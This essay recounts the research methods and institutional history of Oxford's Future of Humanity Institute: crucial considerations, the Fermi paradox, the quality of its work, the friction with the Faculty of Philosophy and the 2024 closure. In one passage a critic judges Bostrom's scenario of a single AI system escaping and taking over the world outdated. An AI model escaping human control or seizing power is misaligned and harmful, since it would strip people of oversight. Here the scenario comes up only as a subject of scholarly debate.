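*Probing the Improbable* is about finding one overlooked fact that changes the answer, and FHI looked for such facts across its research. Bostrom (2014) called them crucial considerations in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a talk at an effective altruism conference in Oxford, and defined one as a consideration that radically changes the expected value of pursuing some high-level subgoal. The transcript, *Crucial Considerations*, gives the example of a traveller who has been following a compass and then notices that the magnet has come loose. The traveller may be going in entirely the wrong direction, so walking faster or choosing better shoes won't help.

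In his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom argued that utilitarians should put safety well ahead of speed in settling the universe. If the universe could support enormous numbers of happy people, then on a utilitarian view each year's delay is a huge loss, but extinction would lose the whole future. Suppose, to use an invented round number, that the future could last a billion years. A year's delay would lose about a billionth of it, while cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save an expected hundredth, which is ten million times as much.

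Sandberg describes using quantitative methods for qualitative insight. Nobody knows how long the future could last, but when one quantity is ten million times another, the estimates can be wrong by a factor of a thousand without changing which is larger. Ord in particular liked to work this way, and Ough describes him as someone who would "relentlessly quantify".

*Probing the Improbable* helps to explain a weakness in the method. A factor of ten million protects the conclusion against errors in the numbers, but not against a mistake in the reasoning or a moral theory that leaves something out. Bostrom worked on a puzzle of this kind, Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of a vast reward seems to justify absurd decisions. Another crucial consideration may also reverse the last one. In 2024 Bostrom told Ough that what we don't yet know might "radically change the bottom line".

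Exploratory engineering was another way to get firm results about uncertain things. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, pioneered the method and joined FHI in 2011. He and others used established physics and engineering to describe machines that nobody can build yet and work out what they could do. The result is a lower bound on what future technology could do.

Armstrong and Sandberg used the method in 2013 to ask how far a civilisation could spread, and concluded that travel between galaxies was feasible. This made the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens, considerably harder to resolve, because aliens from many other galaxies could have reached us by now.

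In 2018 Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argued that the Fermi paradox, which an earlier paper of Sandberg's had made harder to explain, largely disappears once people account for their uncertainty. To use invented figures, an average estimate of 100 civilisations in the galaxy could come from a 1% chance of 10,000 and a 99% chance of none. In that case, we shouldn't be surprised to see nobody. Reaching this result took some knowledge of biology, astronomy and probability.

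### What the funders wanted

In its early years, FHI could not freely apply its test for choosing topics. Its first major project was ENHANCE, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008 to study the ethics and social effects of human enhancement. FHI and the Uehiro Centre handled the part on cognition. Sandberg says they produced the required "deliverables" while trying to keep some room for the questions that really interested them.

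Work on unusual problems sometimes also combined disciplines. Bostrom and Ord's "reversal test", from 2006, is a way of detecting bias in favour of the status quo, and it is useful well beyond bioethics. Under the test, someone who thinks it would be bad to raise human intelligence should say whether it would be good to lower it and, if not, why the present level is best.

FHI counted 88 papers, chapters and books from November 2005 to July 2007, as well as 32 papers in preparation and 20 reprints and translations. If Bostrom and three researchers had written all the papers, articles and chapters themselves, each would have produced about twelve a year. Co-authors and associates probably account for some of them. The rate is still remarkable, but it is little evidence of quality.

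The reinsurer Amlin brought FHI a question about systemic risk in insurance. Most of the industry used the same few catastrophe models, so an error in one could hit many firms at once, much as shared mistakes had spread through the banks in 2007 and 2008. FHI studied how shared models create hidden correlations between companies, and how checking for errors selectively can bias models. The project produced a scoring system for systemic risk in 2015, and another Oxford group later took over the research.

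Sandberg calls the insurance research useful but "not a natural fit". Ough heard that the funding obliged FHI to do it and that Sandberg still found it "ravishingly interesting". The work was close to *Probing the Improbable*, since both were about what happens when people trust a model too much. FHI was good at finding its own interests in other people's projects, but it probably would not have chosen insurance without the money.

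### How good was the research?

Cremer, the former research scholar, told Ough that FHI's research may have had an impact but that "a good part of it was of low quality". She thought it might even have harmed people's understanding of global risk. This relates to her objection to treating AI, pandemics and climate change as separate risks. Ough illustrates the objection with factory farming, which makes pandemics more likely because the farms keep the profits while everyone shares the danger. Better protective equipment helps once a disease is spreading, but it does not address the cause.

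The usual reply from FHI's side is that such upstream work is valid but unlikely to give a small institute quick results. That is a reasonable defence of its priorities, but a weaker answer to the charge that dividing the subject into separate boxes distorts the analysis. It also fits poorly with the institute's pride in working on long-term questions other people found hopeless. In Ough's account, Cremer does not name any bad papers, so her criticism of the work's quality is hard to test.

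Oxford argued the opposite in *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, a submission by its philosophers to the national research assessment. As evidence of the quality of Bostrom's work, the submission says that respected journals and publishers had accepted it. His paper with Ćirković and Sandberg had also won its journal's prize for the best article of the year. This is evidence that specialists thought well of some of the work, but a university chooses its best examples for such a submission, and Cremer was talking about the rest as well.

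Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, gave Ough a more mixed verdict. He credited FHI with "significant research" behind its public prominence, and compared it favourably with famous commentators who write about humanity's fate without studying it in depth. But he thought Bostrom's picture of a single AI system escaping and taking over the world had become outdated, because the technology seemed to be moving towards many different systems. He found it "a little harsh" to call this a mistake, since Bostrom was writing before there was much AI to look at, and he accepted that the technology might change direction again.

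Drexler, one of FHI's own researchers, had made a similar criticism in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that people often have little need for a single AI agent with its own goals, and could get most of the benefits from a large collection of specialised services. FHI published this as a technical report, so its members did not all agree, even about the subject of the director's best-known book.

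That counts somewhat against Sandberg's worry about a shared model of the future, but it doesn't settle the matter, because Drexler's report came out five years after the book. *Probing the Improbable* also gives a reason to take the worry seriously. It argues that a second argument makes a conclusion safer only to the extent that it is independent of the first, and it recommends setting up a team of devil's advocates to attack any important safety claim. Colleagues with the same picture of the future can check each other's calculations, but they will find it hard to notice that the picture is wrong. Sandberg now hopes for many institutes like FHI, with different ways of thinking.

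## Why relations with the Faculty of Philosophy broke down

FHI's researchers chose what to study, but the Faculty had to issue their contracts and process the grants that paid for them. By 2020 the two sides could barely work together, and the people who saw the relationship break down disagree about why.

Bostrom, Sandberg and Flynn mainly blame Oxford. Sandberg writes of "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy" and thinks that a fast-moving institute could not function well under rigid rules and slow decisions. According to Cherwell, Bostrom described a "pressure to conform". Flynn put it most bluntly, writing in the forum discussion of Sandberg's report that "FHI died because Oxford killed it", slowly over years.

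Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed the relationship for four years from 2011, replied that the biggest single cause was probably "garden variety incompetence" on Bostrom's part in dealing with the Faculty. The phrase came from the question, and he said later that he would normally have been gentler, but he stood by the claim. He also thought that Oxford had behaved very badly at times, though not much worse than one should expect from a very old institution with more than 10,000 employees. He thought that Bostrom, who knew what Oxford was like and benefited from its name, should have learned to work within its rules or taken FHI somewhere else.

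The university has not publicly given a reason. The only specific one comes from Bostrom, who told Ough it was a lack of "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. This fits both of the other accounts, since an administration can run out of capacity because its own procedures are slow or because one of its institutes is hard to manage.

### Was the friction the price of independence?

Flynn's 308 emails were about one small grant. The funder and the university had both approved it, and the only remaining step was to get the money into FHI's account within the Faculty. Staff jokingly called 308 emails' worth of effort "one Oxford", which comes to almost 26 hours at five minutes per email. Nothing in Flynn's account suggests that anyone objected to the research, so the episode is good evidence of slow administration but not of pressure to conform.

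When Ó hÉigeartaigh arrived in 2011, his colleagues regarded the Faculty's head administrator as a petty tyrant who thwarted everything they wanted to do. Ó hÉigeartaigh went to see him, and they began meeting monthly to discuss FHI's plans. Nearly everything turned out to be possible, although FHI sometimes had to follow a process it had been skipping or inform someone who needed to know. These omissions had been causing the administrator a lot of extra work. After the meetings began, the administrator often worked overtime to help FHI meet deadlines, and one Easter Monday he helped sort out a visa problem for a researcher's wife who was stuck at an airport.

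These meetings show that much of the friction was avoidable in the early 2010s, when FHI was small. They don't show that monthly meetings would have saved FHI in 2020, and Ó hÉigeartaigh expects that resentment later became too entrenched for such meetings to fix. Flynn did similar diplomatic work during his three and a half years at FHI and compared it to being caught between two belt grinders. The comparison suggests pressure from both sides, though he blames Oxford more than Ó hÉigeartaigh does.

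FHI also broke small rules. Ough heard that the university told staff off for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, so the Faculty paid the monthly charges. These offences were trivial, and a more relaxed host might have ignored them. But they didn't help anyone think more freely, and they gave administrators a reason to see FHI as careless.

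Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, defended Bostrom's stubbornness. He argued that similar institutes had given in to outside pressure and lost their intellectual quality, while FHI kept its independence for an unusually long time. In his view, someone who resists such pressure will probably make enemies and visible mistakes. On this view, nearly two decades of original work was a success, even if the relationship with the university ended badly.

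Ó hÉigeartaigh answered that Habryka was combining three things that overlap only a little: protecting the institute's ideas, following the host's procedures, and staying on good terms with the host's staff. He thought an institute with strange ideas should try to be easy to deal with in other ways. He remembered Bostrom being stubborn about a huge range of things, from expensive cups to fonts, and FHI treating many small matters as battles to win. He thought this used up goodwill that FHI needed for more important disputes. But he accepted that this stubbornness had also helped protect FHI's independence, and that he would not have had the courage to make some of Bostrom's decisions.

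After speaking privately with other former FHI staff, Habryka wrote that he had become more sympathetic to the view that FHI's lack of empathy and practicality had harmed both sides. He did not withdraw his praise for Bostrom, but his change of view lends some support to Ó hÉigeartaigh's account because he had initially criticised it.

Sandberg similarly concedes in the final report that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics and sociality", and that it made serious missteps several times because it misjudged how other parts of the university would receive its messages. He recommends finding friendly local people who can translate between the two cultures. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who left FHI for Cambridge, seems to have been such a person.

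Ó hÉigeartaigh has a much stronger argument on small matters of procedure. That is harder to say about hiring and grants, where the Faculty's rules affected who could work at FHI and what they could do.

### What each side counted as good work

Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the Faculty's "currency" was often-cited, peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world". As Bostrom saw it, the Faculty would appoint someone to teach ancient philosophy and, when that person retired 40 years later, appoint someone else to teach it, whereas FHI wanted to hire people for questions that might look quite different in three years.

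Some of FHI's work was valuable by both its own standards and the Faculty's, since Oxford's philosophers used Bostrom's papers as evidence of quality in the national research assessment. But this overlap probably shrank as FHI grew richer, because unrestricted donations gave its members one less reason to produce the work the Faculty valued most.

People in the forum discussion argued about whether Oxford should have been grateful anyway. One asked why FHI needed to manage the relationship at all, since it brought Oxford prestige and money. Another replied that Oxford gave FHI prestige, and that influence is not the same as prestige. A third thought that the list of FHI's best-known ideas impressed admirers but would look short to an ordinary philosophy faculty after nearly 20 years. Cotton-Barratt suggested that FHI had drawn on Oxford's prestige and would later give back more prestige than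 it had taken. If he is right, Oxford took on much of the administrative burden before it could see the full benefit.

Sandberg's most specific complaint is that it was "nearly impossible" to hire people at a senior level if their home discipline belonged to another faculty. The hiring rules also favoured conventional academics, typically postdocs from elite universities, and he says this sometimes practically blocked FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups.

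The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), a research group founded in 2018 to study how to do the most good, is a useful comparison because it belonged to the same Faculty. GPI's job advertisement *Senior Research Fellow in Economics*, published under the Faculty's name, offered four-year posts in partnership with the Department of Economics. Despite the title, the posts were for experienced postdoctoral researchers and paid £41,526 to £49,553 a year, so they don't contradict Sandberg's point about truly senior people.

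GPI's later appointment of Vivalt as director is a stronger counterexample. She explained in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that she was taking leave from the University of Toronto to run it, and GPI lists her research under economics. Leave may have been easier to arrange than a new professorship, and GPI could rely on one partner department, whereas FHI wanted people from many fields. Still, GPI evidently found ways around a barrier that Sandberg describes as almost impassable.

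FHI had also become very large for its position. Ough writes that it outgrew the Faculty, attracted more money and attention, and employed more non-philosophers than philosophers. He gives no staff numbers for the Faculty, so it isn't clear what he was comparing. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, Sandberg compares Oxford to a coral reef with holes where colourful fish can hide. He says FHI grew too big for its hole and could make more room only by upsetting its neighbours. He adds that a growing organisation has to change its relationships with the bodies around it.

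### The Covid forecasting grant

The most serious practical loss that FHI staff describe came during the pandemic. Jan Kulveit, who worked at FHI from 2018 to 2023, led a project that forecast the spread of Covid-19 during the first wave. According to Sandberg, the project reached 10,000 users a day and gave tailored analysis to officials from several governments.

Kulveit wanted to produce medium-range forecasts for the whole world, which could have warned people about a second wave. He told Ough that "we had the best forecasters and some idea about what was coming". A philanthropic funder offered the money, but the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit planned to spend it on outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

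Nobody can know how much good the forecasts would have done, since governments had other forecasts and often acted late on those. But this case is much harder to blame on FHI's manners than the SIM card is. Someone offered money for urgent work, and the university could not take it in time. Kulveit blamed a mismatch between the speed of the crisis and the speed at which academic institutions process grants, and he feared the same would happen with other risks FHI studied. This supports the view that FHI and a university faculty were badly matched, even if nobody in the Faculty acted out of spite.

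Some of FHI's impatience came from its ideas. Ough connects it to "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom's paper on how much is lost through delay. The paper puts safety first, so it supports haste mainly for work that makes humanity safer. FHI's members believed they were doing such work, which must have made each lost month harder to accept.

### From the freeze to the closure

The freeze on hiring and fundraising came before the events that later attracted the most attention. A former employee denied that it was merely part of a general pause at Oxford during the pandemic, pointing out that GPI kept recruiting. Every former FHI employee Ough spoke to believed that the Faculty and university intended the freeze and similar measures to throttle their work. They may be right, but an overstretched administration could also have stopped hiring at its most demanding institute for practical reasons. Without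 an explanation from the Faculty, the freeze alone is not enough to establish the motive.

Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020, when new rules and limits were multiplying. Instead, FHI asked Open Philanthropy, its biggest donor, to tell Oxford's vice-chancellor, the head of the university, that the institute should have more autonomy. Ough doesn't say exactly when FHI made this request, but FHI staff told him it was badly received. The request was understandable, given how much money Open Philanthropy had donated. But it bypassed the Faculty, and university leaders may have thought that a donor was trying to influence how they ran the university.

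In August 2021, Cotton-Barratt resigned. His letter criticising Bostrom's management reached the Faculty, though he did not send it there, and Bostrom said that it "set us back administratively by about a year". The freeze predated the letter, but the letter may well have made the Faculty less willing to lift it, because a respected senior member had now written that the director neglected the relationship.

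FHI's position weakened further in 2022. Sandberg reports that the institute lost the ability to update its own website that year. Late in the year, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's businesses collapsed after a huge fraud. He had been planning large donations to causes close to FHI's, and some FHI staff had spent time with his circle in the Bahamas. The scandal damaged the reputation of effective altruists generally.

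In January 2023 Bostrom learned that a critic was about to publish an email that Bostrom had sent to a mailing list in 1996, when he was 23. In it he claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur to illustrate how others would hear this. Bostrom published the email himself with an apology in which he called it "disgusting". He also discussed possible causes of differences in cognitive ability in the apology, and some FHI staff, as well as outsiders, disapproved of it.

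The university suspended Bostrom while it investigated and barred him from contacting his colleagues or doing any FHI work. In August 2023 a university representative told him that "we do not consider you to be a racist" and that the university considered his apology sincere. He then returned to his duties.

According to Bostrom, the university later said that the email had nothing to do with its decision to close FHI. The timing partly supports this, since the freeze began more than two years before the email became public. But the affair could still have harmed FHI, even if it was not a reason for the closure. Ough heard that while Bostrom was suspended, the university refused to discuss FHI's future with the remaining staff, saying this was a matter for the director. FHI therefore had nobody who could negotiate for it for about seven months, at a time when it was in serious trouble. A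 few months after Bostrom returned, the Faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts.

The closure was as badly organised as what came before it. In March 2024 Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, was working in the office when a university IT worker told him that the institute was closing and he would have to return his computer. Hammond was not surprised to find out this way. Bostrom, who was writing in the Alps, told Ough that the news was a relief, because he had expected the Faculty to let FHI "bleed out".

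Bostrom says the university told him the reason was a lack of capacity. Sandberg, who was also at FHI, gives this some support by blaming the unspent part of the 2018 grant partly on the Faculty's limited administrative capacity for hiring. But FHI had money, and without the freeze it could presumably have paid for more administrators. By the end, the people who cited the shortage had therefore at least partly caused it by imposing the freeze. At a farewell gathering in a pub, Ord called FHI's death "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes.

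### Whether Oxford was worth the cost

The AI governance team did get out, and Sandberg writes that it has had great success as an independent organisation.

The rest of FHI considered several ways to leave the Faculty of Philosophy. Senior staff discussed joining one of Oxford's colleges, which are largely self-governing, and talked with the Faculty of Physics about a transfer. They suspected that the Faculty of Philosophy had sabotaged the transfer, but Ough reports no direct evidence of this. They also considered leaving Oxford altogether, but hesitated because they valued their connection to the university.

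In the early years, FHI benefited from its connection to Oxford. James Martin gave his money to the university, and Oxford's name made it easier for people to take strange questions seriously. Even in 2018, Bostrom wrote a poem, which Sandberg prints, praising the "spaces and hiding places" within Oxford's inefficiency. By then, though, FHI had a bestselling book and a funder that shared its goals, so it needed Oxford's name less, while the administrative burden was growing. Bostrom later wished he had closed FHI in 2019 or 2020, which suggests that he came to weigh the benefits and burdens similarly. An institute outside the university would also have lost some things, such as easy access to Oxford's doctoral students.

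Several of FHI's former members have since chosen to work outside universities. As of 2025, Ord and Moorhouse were at Forethought, an Oxford nonprofit with no university affiliation that studies the transition to extremely capable AI. Sandberg had joined the Mimir Center, part of an independent research institute in Stockholm. He doubts that modern academia is the best place for the research he wants to do. Bostrom, who told Ough that he had had his "fill of academia", became principal researcher at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. Someone in the forum discussion found that it had registered as a company in August 2023, eight months before FHI closed.

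Similar work has also continued within Oxford. The Oxford Martin School's AI governance initiative (AIGI) received 80 submissions for a workshop it held at a machine learning conference in 2025. FHI's former neighbour, the Uehiro Centre, has become the Uehiro Oxford Institute, according to the University of Oxford's *New Interim Director for Uehiro Oxford Institute*.

Ough used the survival of the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) to show that a more conventional institute could cope with the Faculty's bureaucracy. But GPI closed at the end of July 2025, about 15 months after FHI. Its closing page gives no reason, and the closure alone does not show that the Faculty forced it out too. GPI could still recruit when FHI could not, and it published many peer-reviewed papers of the kind the Faculty valued. It may also have made less work for Oxford's administrators, since Open Philanthropy sent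 part of a £2,395,000 award for GPI's operating costs through an outside charity. GPI is therefore still some evidence that FHI's difficulties were not inevitable, but it no longer shows that an institute of this kind could last in the Faculty.

Within four months of closing FHI, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the Faculty of Philosophy, promising "big-picture thinking" about AI and human flourishing. Ough assumes that Oxford designed it to replace FHI, with new staff and much more classical philosophy, though nobody at Oxford seems to have said so. If the Faculty was willing to host the lab, it probably did not object to big questions about the future in themselves. Its quarrel with FHI was more likely about how the institute approached those questions and how hard it was to manage.
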